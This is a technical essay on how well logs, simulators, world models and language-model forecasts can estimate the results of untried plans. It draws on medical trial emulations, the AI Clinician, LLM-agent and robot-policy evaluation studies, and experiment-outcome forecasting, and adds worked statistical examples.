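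*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 emulations with the trials they emulated. Each study gives its result as a ratio, such as 0.8 for a treatment that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a fifth. The emulations' ratios were on average 0.97 times the trials', with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so there was no clear overall bias. Individual pairs agreed much less well, with a correlation of 0.58. In about 40% of pairs the emulation's ratio was at least 20% away from the trial's, and only half of the pairs agreed on statistical significance. Errors like these may cancel out in the average value of a policy, but not in the score of a single plan.

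Agreement was better when the records allowed a close copy of the trial, with a correlation of 0.83 in the 62 pairs that met the review's criteria for close emulation. The best-known project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, found the same pattern. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* reports an overall correlation of 0.82 for 32 drug trials emulated with three insurance databases. Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* reports 0.93 for the 16 trials that the databases could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers made that split after seeing the results, so 0.93 may be somewhat too high. They had also chosen trials that looked feasible to emulate.

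Much of the remaining disagreement came from comparing slightly different things. Wang and colleagues' later analysis of 29 of these trials, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three features explained a substantial share of the differences: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data don't record it; a requirement that patients stop an existing treatment on joining the trial; and drugs that took a long time to work. A migration log could have the same problem if "phased plan" meant one procedure to the proposer and another to the people who carried it out.

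Small choices in the analysis can also reverse the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish registry study that emulated the IDEAL trial and got a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Traditional analyses of the same question got the opposite result because of survivor bias, which arises when patients count as treated only if they live long enough to receive the treatment. An operator would make the same mistake by labelling a migration "phased" only once its second phase began, because every phased migration that failed in its first phase would then be counted as a failure of some other plan.

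The direction of the errors is less clear. Emulations based on insurance claims gave ratios 0.89 times those of the trials. The review had converted every outcome to an unfavourable one, such as death, so a lower ratio should mean that the treatment looked better than in the trial. But the review describes these emulations as underestimating the effect. For respiratory outcomes the figure was 1.20, based on only five pairs.

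Less careful studies do worse. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 earlier reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial results. Although that median is close to 1, 43.2% of the differences were extreme by the paper's definition. In 17.6% of comparisons, the two results pointed in opposite directions and their difference was statistically significant.

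All the emulations in the 2026 review came after the trials they copied, so the analysts could have known the answer, which nobody scoring a rejected plan can. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of studies that used routine health data and appeared before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated treatment effects, with a ratio of 1.31 for mortality. Hindsight can't explain the whole gap between 0.97 and 1.31, because the older studies also used looser designs, but their analysts were in a position closer to the operator's, with no trial result to consult.

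### The AI Clinician

Researchers have also used medical records to evaluate policies that make a series of decisions for each patient. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients whose blood pressure falls too low receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate how to balance the two.

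Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, a system published in 2018 that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggested doses for that state.

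The evidence that following the system's suggested doses would save lives came from existing records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when doctors had given the doses the system would have suggested. It concludes that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians".

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because doctors may agree with the system more often on patients who are easier to treat. Suppose the dose has no effect on mortality, and there are 1,000 mild cases, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 severe cases, of whom 40% die. Doctors give the suggested dose to 80% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones. Of the 1,100 patients who got the suggested dose, 200 (18%) die, compared with 300 (33%) of the 900 who got some other dose, so the system appears to cut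 mortality by almost half.

Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but a hidden confounder remains if patients assigned to the same state, out of 750, differ in ways that only their doctor could see.

The curse of horizon applies here too, because a three-day stay contains 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the system's dose in each block, about one patient in 262,000 would receive the recommended dose in all 18, so probably none of the 17,083 patients would have.

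Better methods have not settled how closely logged-data estimates match real results. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that reinforcement learning for sepsis still faced a "severe evaluation challenge", partly because doctors understand the disease too poorly to say which intermediate results count as progress. They proposed a new reward and a new off-policy estimator, but that estimator must also be checked against real results.

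A later experiment tested how advice from Imperial's AI Clinician affects prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment of the system. Neither study measured whether patients live longer when doctors follow its advice. The 2026 review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation, with little prospective use.

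### LLM agents

LLM agents make long sequences of decisions and act in free text. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether any estimator could rank such agents from logs alone. They used four text environments: HotpotQA (searching documents to answer questions), ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), ALFWorld (household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Each comparison used logs of 256 to 744 runs. The agents being evaluated were related models with different training, and none of the logged runs were theirs.

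Liu and colleagues created agents of varying quality by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each agent's actions with random ones. They ran each version in the real environment for 64 to 128 episodes and compared the resulting ranking with each estimator's. Five of the six comparisons ranked five versions of one agent, and the sixth ranked ten versions from two HotpotQA agents.

| Estimator | Mean rank correlation | Range over six comparisons |
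|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | +0.82 | +0.67 to +0.90 |
| Self-normalised weighting | +0.48 | 0.00 to +0.97 |
| Fitted-Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 to +0.82 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to +0.40 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 to +0.21 |

The weighting methods failed because the weights became extreme. When half of the actions were random, the likelihood ratios for logged runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰ for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Self-normalised weighting avoided such huge estimates by putting nearly all the weight on a single run, and Liu and colleagues attribute its good correlations to ties from numerical rounding.

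This was a hard test for these methods because their assumptions did not hold. The logging models always chose their most likely next token, so the logs had no random variation. Liu and colleagues gave the weighting methods the models' token probabilities as a stand-in for propensities, but software sometimes changed an action before carrying it out. In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to go to a garbage can when it was already there, and the software replaced this illegal move with "go to cabinet 1". The probability of the agent's text was therefore not the probability of the action carried out. The results show that importance weighting is unusable on logs like these, but not that it would fail if whole plans were chosen at random with recorded probabilities.

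Fitted-Q evaluation at first had a correlation of about +0.9 in every comparison. Liu and colleagues had followed the protocol of COBS, a 2019 benchmark suite for off-policy evaluation. That protocol estimates a partly random agent's value by mixing the value of the best action with the average value of all actions. The best action is always worth at least as much as the average, so the estimate falls as the share of random actions rises, whatever the log contains. When they trained a separate model for each share, the mean correlation dropped to +0.10.

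### How the diffusion world model works

The most successful estimator was Liu and colleagues' own method, which learns a simulator from the log and runs the new agent inside it. It turns each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. A diffusion model then predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action, starting with random numbers and refining them in 50 steps. A small adapter translates the prediction into a form the agent can read, and the agent picks its next action. This cycle repeats up to 30 times, and the estimate is usually an average over 32 such runs.

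At each refinement step, the method also steers the predicted observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely. The theory behind this has a flaw. Liu and colleagues reweight logged runs as importance weighting does, but don't divide by the old policy's probabilities, which they don't know. They claim that a perfect model of the log would still reproduce the new policy's runs exactly, but this fails even for a single decision. If the old policy picks X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and the new policy picks each half the time, the products are 0.45 and 0.05. These scale to 90% and 10%, which is the old policy again. Dividing by the old policy's probabilities would leave nothing to steer, because a shop's next page doesn't depend on what the shopper will do after seeing it. The steering may still help in practice. In one test, the WebShop correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.30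 without it.

The correlation of +0.82 is also less impressive than it looks, because random actions make an agent worse, so anyone could rank the five versions by their share of random actions without a log. On the published success rates, the world model never did better than this simple rule. Both had a correlation of 0.90 on HotpotQA and on WebShop. The rule had 0.97 on ScienceWorld, where the world model had 0.82, and 0.97 and 1.00 on the two ALFWorld agents, where the world model had 0.67 and 0.80. The same objection led Liu and colleagues to reject the first fitted-Q results. The comparison that pools two HotpotQA agents is more informative, because the estimator has to rank different agents as well as different shares of random actions. The world model's correlation there was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

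The other intervals are even wider. For one ALFWorld agent, the interval runs from −0.91 to +1.00. For the other, five repetitions with different random seeds gave correlations from −0.50 to +1.00, and the reported 0.80 comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them.

The estimates are too high to use as absolute values. In all 25 published pairs, the estimate exceeded the true score, by 0.30 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version of the second ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25% of its real runs, but the world model's estimate was 0.79.

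Two of the ALFWorld estimates are for the same policy, because both agents become identical when all their actions are random. That policy never succeeded in the real environment, but its estimate was 0.54 from the world model trained on one log and 0.78 from the model trained on the other. The 0.78 is higher than the first model's estimate for any version of its agent, including one that actually succeeded 15% of the time. Operators therefore can't compare scores from world models trained on different logs.

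Some of the overestimation may come from training, because Liu and colleagues showed the model successful runs five times as often as they occurred. The published algorithm may add to it because it scores each simulated run by its highest value at any step, and the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high. The main text instead describes a sum of predicted rewards. Checking the model's error on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between that error and the accuracy of the model's estimates.

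### How much error to expect

For routine migrations with a recorded lottery, the allocation benchmark is the best guide. Suppose the lottery also covered hard migrations, so that overlap held everywhere. The true values of proposers A and B are 0.74 and 0.78. If each estimate has a typical error of 3%, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the operator would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in nine, or about one time in four with importance weighting's 6% error. The errors here have no fixed direction, and a larger log reduces them.

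When people choose the plans, the medical comparisons suggest that the average of many estimates can be close to the truth even if individual estimates are far off. More data doesn't fix this, because the errors come from unrecorded reasons for the choices and from mismatched definitions. I expect the estimates to be too high for plans that skilled selectors favored, as in the earlier example of servers with undocumented dependencies. The studies done before their trials also gave overly optimistic estimates.

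One option for long sequences is to score each step separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) scores a health coach's choice of tool and style one turn at a time. Fewer than 0.3% of the weights reached the cap of 50, so extreme weights were rare. The paper does not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of a whole conversation. Users rated 80% of turns, and which turns they rated was partly predictable, so the estimator also had to correct for missing ratings. Scoring a migration this way would ignore how its steps depend on each other.

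None of these tests covers a long plan for a one-off job, such as moving a company's entire data centre. Liu and colleagues needed at least 64 real runs to measure one agent's success rate, and their benchmark was still noisy. Even if the operator also carried out the rejected relocation plan, a single success would be weak evidence about whether the plan had a 50% or a 90% chance of working. The operator can check an estimator for such plans only by pooling its predictions over many different jobs. The score for any single plan depends almost entirely on the model used to estimate it.

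## Simulators that play a plan out

A simulator can run a plan that was rejected. The operator has never used proposer B on a hard migration, but can load such a migration into a simulator, carry out B's plan there and see how it ends. The diffusion world model for LLM agents worked this way, and its success estimates were 30 to 78 percentage points too high. Robotics allows closer comparisons between simulated and real results, because researchers can start the same policy from the same scene in a simulator and on a physical robot.

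### How a simulated run becomes a score

A run begins with an initial state s₀, which describes the job before anyone touches it. For a migration, this might be the size of the databases, the services that depend on them and the current traffic. The plan, or the agent carrying it out, picks an action a₀, such as starting a live copy. The simulator draws the next state s₁ from its own estimate of what follows, P̂(s₁|s₀,a₀). This might be a finished copy with 40 mismatched records. The agent chooses its next action in light of that state, and the loop repeats until the cutover succeeds, the agent rolls back or the run reaches a step limit. A judge then turns the finished run into a number J, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate is the average over n runs:

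V̂ = (1/n) Σ J(runᵢ)

Suppose B succeeds in 45 of 100 simulated hard migrations. The standard error of that 45% is about 5 points, and 10,000 runs would cut it to about 0.5. But extra runs only make the estimate of the simulator's success rate more precise. That rate can differ from the real one if the starting states don't resemble real jobs, the predicted transitions are wrong, real staff wouldn't follow the plan as the simulated agent does, or the judge makes mistakes.

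How accurate the simulator needs to be depends on the decision. B beats A as long as it succeeds on more than 10% of hard migrations, so the simulated 45% could be almost 35 points too high and the operator would still pick the better proposer.

### Hand-built and learned simulators

In a hand-built simulator, engineers write the rules that produce the next state. A robotics simulator, for example, computes motion and contact from equations of physics. Such rules apply to untried plans, provided the rules cover every mechanism the plan triggers. If a simulator of a server network leaves out an undocumented dependency between servers, it will pass plans that would fail because of that dependency.

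A world model learns its transitions from recorded ones, so nobody has to write the rules, but the overlap problem returns at the level of single steps. If the log contains live copies of hard servers made under A's plans, the model can learn from them what a live copy does under B's. If nobody has ever rehearsed a cutover on a hard server, the model can only extrapolate from routine ones. The simulated run looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to check the log to see which steps the recorded data covers.

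### How small errors grow over a long plan

A simulator can be accurate at every step and still be wrong about the whole plan. Suppose that in any state, the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most ε. One can then pair real runs with simulated ones so that a pair still in agreement stays in agreement at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps, the share of pairs that have parted is at most

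1 − (1 − ε)^H

If the simulator's per-step error is ε = 0.01, the real and simulated success rates can differ by at most 18 percentage points for a 20-step plan and 63 for a 100-step plan.

Real errors are often smaller than this limit because they partly cancel, but errors in one direction add up. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a true success rate of 95% and a simulated rate of 97%. The whole plan's true success rate is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but its simulated rate is 54%. A rival plan has five riskier steps, each with a true rate of 84% and a simulated rate of 86%. Its overall true rate is 42% and its simulated rate is 47%. The simulator overestimates every step of both plans by 2 percentage points, yet it ranks the worse plan first because the error compounds over more steps.

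The calculation also assumes that ε holds in every state a simulated run reaches, which is a further problem for world models. Developers usually measure prediction error from recorded states, but after the first step, a world model predicts from its own output. A small error moves the run away from the training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's errors grow over short videos of a robot arm pushing objects. With ordinary training, perceptual error on frames 15 to 29 was about 1.9 times the error on frames 1 to 14. Training a model on its own output makes it more tolerant of flawed inputs, but it can also weaken the link between action and result, because the model learns to predict the recorded next frame from a scene in which the recorded action never took place. *RoboWorld*'s method mixes slightly self-generated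 inputs with recorded ones, which lowered the ratio to about 1.5.

Errors grow much more over a full task. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a video world model the first frame and the recorded robot actions from ten episodes lasting 61 to 105 seconds. A version trained on short clips lost 18.3 decibels of picture accuracy between its first and last 3.2 seconds, a roughly 68-fold rise in squared pixel error. A version trained on whole episodes, with a memory that kept the opening scene and a thinned-out history, lost 6.0 decibels, a fourfold rise. The robot's actions were correct throughout this test, but a policy choosing its own actions also reacts to the flawed picture, so its behaviour drifts too.

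### Robot policies in simulation and in reality

The full RoboWorld system's results agree most closely with those from physical robots. They were compared with RoboArena, a leaderboard of policies tested on real robots. The system's world model was trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings made with the same kind of robot set-up. Jeon and colleagues started eight publicly available policies from the opening camera images of real RoboArena episodes and let them act in generated video for 30 seconds per run. The 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

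GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 5, using one frame per second. The scale allows partial credit because the world model sometimes ruins a run that the policy was handling well, for instance by making an object vanish or change shape when the robot touches it. The average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. The rank correlation was 0.970, about what would result from swapping two neighbouring policies in the ranking.

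The judge strongly affected these figures. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.901 when a plain success rate replaced the graded scale, and it was 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge on the graded scale. Jeon and colleagues compared about 100 of GPT-4o's scores with human scores and found that GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. GPT-4o sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Raising every policy's score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, so this leniency could not have shown up in the agreement with the leaderboard.

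*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies' scores in simulation and in the real world on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile. The team trained a separate world model for each task on about 600 episodes of a person operating the robot. They then ran four types of policy, each at several stages of training, from 20 starting layouts per task in both settings. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on every task, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly higher on all but block pushing.

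The 20 layouts came from the simulator's own training distribution, so the test was easy, and it was also small. On a pass-or-fail task, 20 trials at a true success rate of 50% give a standard error of 11 percentage points. Results from many policies can together reveal a consistent bias, but 20 trials are too few to tell whether the simulator is off by 5 points for one of them.

PrimeSim's test measured absolute scores more precisely, with 300 starting states for each of eight policies. The policies' true success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The world model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates differed from the true rates by 2.8 points on average and 7.0 at most. Two independent sets of 300 runs would typically differ by about 3 points by chance alone, though the difference should be smaller here because both sets started from the same states.

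The comparison used LIBERO, a hand-built physics simulator, as the truth, so the 2.8 points measure the gap between two simulators. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence from policies acting inside the model comes from simulation. They judged success with an automatic classifier that they had tuned on images from the same set of tasks. It counted a run as successful if any frame looked successful, a rule that is more lenient for longer runs.

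The rival world model in the same test misranked the three best policies, even though its correlation with LIBERO was 0.91. It underestimated their success rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Their true rates were 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0%, but their simulated rates were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. The best policy got the lowest simulated rate of the three, so an operator who used this model to choose among them would have picked the wrong one.

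### What a correlation over eight policies leaves open

A correlation doesn't change when one set of scores is shifted or stretched. Suppose eight policies have true success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, and a simulator halves each rate and adds 45 points. The correlation is exactly 1, but the simulated rates run from 50% to 85%. An operator who accepts anything scoring at least 60% will accept a policy that fails 70% of the time. Correcting the scale requires real results for several policies, which the simulator was meant to replace. RoboWorld's comparison can't reveal such an error because it compares rubric points with leaderboard points, and neither is a predicted success rate.

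The correlation also depends on how different the candidates are. If a simulator's errors are unrelated to the true success rates, then

r = σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_error²)

where σ_true is the spread of the true rates and σ_error the spread of the errors. With a true spread of 20 points and an error spread of 4, r is 0.98. If the operator has already discarded the weak candidates and the rest have a spread of 3 points, the same simulator has an r of 0.6. Tests tend to include policies of very different quality, while selectors often have to choose among good ones.

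RoboWorld's 0.989 is also based on only eight policies. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998, which is still high. But that interval is valid only if the eight policies are a random sample of those the simulator will have to score next, so it doesn't cover a policy that behaves in a new way. There is some evidence that RoboWorld transfers to new scenes, because the RoboArena scenes were not in its training data. However, the robot set-up was the same and the tasks were similar.

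Jeon and colleagues also tried settings far from the training data. They used an image editor to turn real opening images into eight unusual places, including a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and kept 746 of the results. The scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard recorded performance in the original settings, and nobody ran the robots in the new ones. A simulator unaffected by the new background would also reproduce the old ranking. The test shows that the simulated ranking is stable when the scenery changes, but the real ranking might be different in a mine.

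### Whether simulated plans fail for the right reasons

An operator may want to know why a plan failed in simulation, either to repair it or to judge whether it would also fail in reality. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on this in *WorldFailBench*. The main test used 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, with five policies per task and 50 runs of each policy on each task. Two experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage where it happened, and a third settled disagreements. A planning failure meant going for the wrong object or doing things in the wrong order, and an execution failure meant doing the right step badly, for example by dropping the object.

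They also ran the same policies again in RoboTwin itself, to find out how well a perfect simulator would do given ordinary chance variation.

| Measure | RoboTwin rerun | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Correlation of failure types | 0.814 | 0.402 | −0.102 |
| Correlation of failure stages | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |
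| Average error in how often each failure type occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 points | 33.5 points |

These success-rate correlations are far below RoboWorld's, partly because the methods differ. RoboWorld averaged each policy's score over all its tasks before comparing it with the leaderboard, so errors on individual tasks could cancel. Zhang and colleagues computed the correlation across the five policies within each task, then averaged the correlations over tasks. Their seven models also did not include RoboWorld's. The task-level figure is more relevant to scoring single plans.

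In a task where a robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of its reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. When one world model simulated the task, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer working from the simulated runs would have tried to improve the robot's placing, although most of the failures in the reference runs happened during grasping.

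In the last part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues looked for conditions under which a policy stops working. They moved, rotated or resized one object until they found neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured both again with fresh runs. This gave 60 pairs in RoboTwin. The world models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In the most extreme case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees took a policy from 100% success to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points.

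This result is the most worrying one for the operator, because the point of simulating B on hard migrations is to learn how much worse it does there than on routine ones. A simulator with this weakness would tend to predict B's 90% routine success rate for hard jobs too. But predictions that change too little aren't always high. In a LIBERO task where a policy had to put away a book, turning the book from 40 to 50 degrees reduced the true success rate from 100% to 70%, while three world models predicted 0% at both angles.

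Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the models with a real humanoid robot, using four policy versions for each of two tasks. The models' average error in predicting how often each type of failure occurred ranged from 9 to 24 points. The researchers did not repeat the robot trials, so it is unclear how much of this error was due to chance. The best model also depended on the task. One model had the highest failure-type correlation of the six for sweeping up trash (0.51) and the lowest for collecting clothes (−0.21). A model's accuracy on one task was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the other, although all these correlations are rough because there were only four policies per task.

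### Simulated people

Some plans work only if people respond to them. Suppose a migration requires 10,000 customers to confirm their passwords before the cutover, and two proposers write different notices asking for this. A simulation can give a language model a customer's profile and one of the notices, ask what the customer does next, and pass the answer on to the next step. Each notice's score is the share of simulated customers who confirm in time. El and Zou's experiments simulated their audiences in a similar way, so the gains in sales and votes were among simulated shoppers and voters.

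Such a simulation can pick the right notice and still misjudge the benefit of switching. Suppose 40% of real customers respond to the first notice and 50% to the second, while the simulated rates are 80% and 85%. The simulated benefit is 5 points, but the real one is 10. A simulation with an accurate average can also be wrong about individuals. If half of the customers respond in reality and half respond in the simulation, but the two groups are unrelated, the simulation is right about any given customer only half the time. It can still be used to choose one notice for everybody, but it doesn't help decide whom to phone.

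A large simulated population can also give a false sense of precision. If one language model plays all 10,000 customers, a mistake about how customers read notices affects all of them. When the errors of any two simulated customers have correlation ρ, n simulated customers give about as much precision as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 10,000 customers give about as much precision as 20 independent ones.

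One likely source of such a shared error is that every simulated customer reads the notice, while many real customers never open it. The operator can reduce this error by taking the opening rate from past mailings and simulating only what customers do after opening the notice. A new notice's wording can still change both how many customers open it and what they do next, so the simulation is most useful for notices that resemble earlier ones. The operator can check other notices by sending each one to a small random group of real customers.

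### Guarantees that hold inside a model

Davidad's Open Agency Architecture aims to use a formal world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the world behaves, to prove that a plan will meet people's stated requirements with high probability. Such a proof covers every run that the model allows, including rare ones that a thousand simulated runs might miss, but not runs that the model leaves out.

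The earlier calculation shows how this limits the guarantee. If the model's probabilities are off by at most ε at each of H steps, then

real chance of failure ≤ proven chance of failure + 1 − (1 − ε)^H

Suppose a proof puts the chance of a failed migration at 0.1%, the plan has 20 steps, and ε is 0.001. The real chance could be as high as 2.1%, and a better proof could remove only the 0.1%, because the rest comes from the model's own error. To guarantee 0.1% overall, the operator would need ε to be below about 0.00005. Only observation can establish that, because ε describes the gap between the model and the real servers. Observations are scarce for the kinds of plans that selectors reject.

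A designer can instead use a set of models and prove a result for the worst of them, which holds if the real world behaves like any model in the set. This reflects the uncertainty better, but it can exclude good plans. If the set allows B any success rate on hard migrations, only the bottom of B's interval, 0.72, is guaranteed, and the operator keeps A (0.74) although B is better. If the set rules out success rates below 20%, B's guaranteed value rises to 0.76 and the operator picks B. The proof is equally valid either way, so the choice between A and B depends on the evidence for the 20% minimum.

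## Language models that predict a plan's result

Unlike a simulator, a language model can forecast a migration's result without playing out each step. The operator gives it a description of the servers and the text of B's plan, and asks how likely the migration is to succeed. It will produce a forecast for any plan that someone can write down, including kinds of plan that no log contains. These forecasts are easiest to check for machine-learning experiments, where a researcher can run ten proposed changes to a training program from the same starting point and compare the results with the forecasts.

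### Forecasts of 288 changes

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started from a working program for each of eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The tasks included spotting toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares. Three language models each proposed four changes to the program, then two further changes to each new version, making 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The researchers asked for improvements in half of the ideas and for plausible changes that would make the score worse in the other half, so that the results would include both gains and losses. The model that proposed an idea also wrote the code. After the team excluded ideas with failed runs or unusable forecasts, 269 remained.

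Five models then forecast the new score for each idea. Their input was the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the exact code change. Because the tasks use different units, the researchers expressed every score change in σ, the standard deviation of the real score changes on that task.

They fitted a straight line to the forecasts against the real changes. Its R² is the share of variation in the forecasts that the line explains, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Its slope is how much the forecast rises, on average, when the real change is 1σ larger.

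| Forecasting model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Average real change per 1σ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

The best model thus explains about half of the variance. Its accuracy varied between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02 across tasks. Some individual forecasts were very accurate and others were far off. In a task about requests for free pizza, one idea was to add a column naming the giver, and a request with a named giver has presumably succeeded. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ, and the real gain was 2.75σ. In the dog-breed task, a stronger penalty on large model weights improved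 the score by 1.00σ, but Opus 5.5 had forecast a loss of 1.29σ. GPT-6 Astra was also wrong, since it had proposed the change as one that would hurt the score.

Each idea was tested only once, so some of the scatter is chance variation in training. Nobody knows what R² a perfect forecaster would reach on these tasks.

All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When the real change was +2σ, Opus 5.5 forecast about +1.2σ on average. But an operator scoring a rejected plan has only the forecast and needs to know what real change to expect from it. A slope below 1 doesn't by itself mean that the real change will be larger than the forecast. Suppose every change is the sum of a foreseeable part and an equally variable unforeseeable part, and a forecaster always gets the foreseeable part right. When the total is +2σ, on average half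 of it was foreseeable, so the average forecast is +1σ and the slope is 0.5. Yet when this forecaster predicts +1σ, the real change is +1σ on average.

A forecaster whose forecasts are right on average has a slope equal to its R². All five slopes in the table are larger than the corresponding R², so the forecasts are too large on average. The last column divides R² by the slope, which gives the average real change when a model forecasts a change of 1σ. An operator should shrink Opus 5.5's forecasts by about a fifth and Kimi K3's by more than a third. Chance variation in the runs doesn't explain why the slopes exceed R², because it lowers both in the same proportion.

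Another test bears on whether such forecasts could score competing plans. Two models each implemented the other's ideas as well as their own, and for 58 of 66 ideas the two results were within 0.25σ of each other. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices to the implementer, or runs that one implementer cut short. A precisely written plan therefore gave nearly the same result whichever model implemented it.

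The second test checked whether models favour their own ideas, which would matter if the same model both proposed and scored plans. Models' forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01σ more favourable than other models' forecasts for those ideas (interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ). However, the proposers had nothing to gain from a high forecast, and their instructions forbade them to mention how much an idea might help.

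### What the top-ranked idea is worth

An operator with eight ideas and money for one would naturally run the idea with the highest forecast. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this idea's gain over the average idea is, on average, √R² times the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove the formula behind this rule. It assumes that forecasts and real gains follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, which equals √R² when the correlation is positive. If an idea's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, its expected gain is ρσz above the average gain. The highest of K forecasts is on average e_K standard deviations above the mean, so the idea with that forecast gains

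ρ σ e_K

over the average idea. The truly best idea gains σe_K, because it is the highest of K draws from the gains themselves. Dividing the two leaves ρ. With eight ideas e_K is 1.42, so the best idea is 1.42σ above average, while Opus 5.5's favourite is about 1.0σ above average and Kimi K3's about 0.5σ.

The gain is measured from the average idea, so if the average proposal worsens the score by 1σ, Opus 5.5's top choice leaves it about where it was and the operator has used the budget for no improvement. The bell curve is also only an approximation. Most of the 269 real changes were close to zero and a few were large, so the result depends heavily on whether the model identifies the rare large gain. Half of the ideas were attempts to make the score worse, which probably made the outcomes more varied than they would be among sincere proposals. Less varied candidates would lower the correlation,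 as with the robot policies.

The same model converts a correlation into the chance of picking the better of two ideas, which is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to judging 75% of pairs correctly. Lee and colleagues use this conversion to ask whether more candidate plans can make up for a weaker judge. A judge that is right on 61.5% of pairs would need 907 candidates to match what a judge right on 79.4% gets from eight. On these assumptions, adding candidates is a poor substitute for a better judge.

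### What past results add

Bansal's forecasters had no record of earlier experiments on the task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much such records help. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research environments, and the experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Each environment has a fixed starting recipe, data, budget and measure of success for a task such as training a small language model or speeding up a model's output. Claude Opus 5 forecast the gain from changes it had not seen.

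In five environments, the researchers compared forecasts made with and without records from the same environment. The records raised the mean rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. The smallest improvement, from 0.48 to 0.62, was in a code-training environment with only 34 records.

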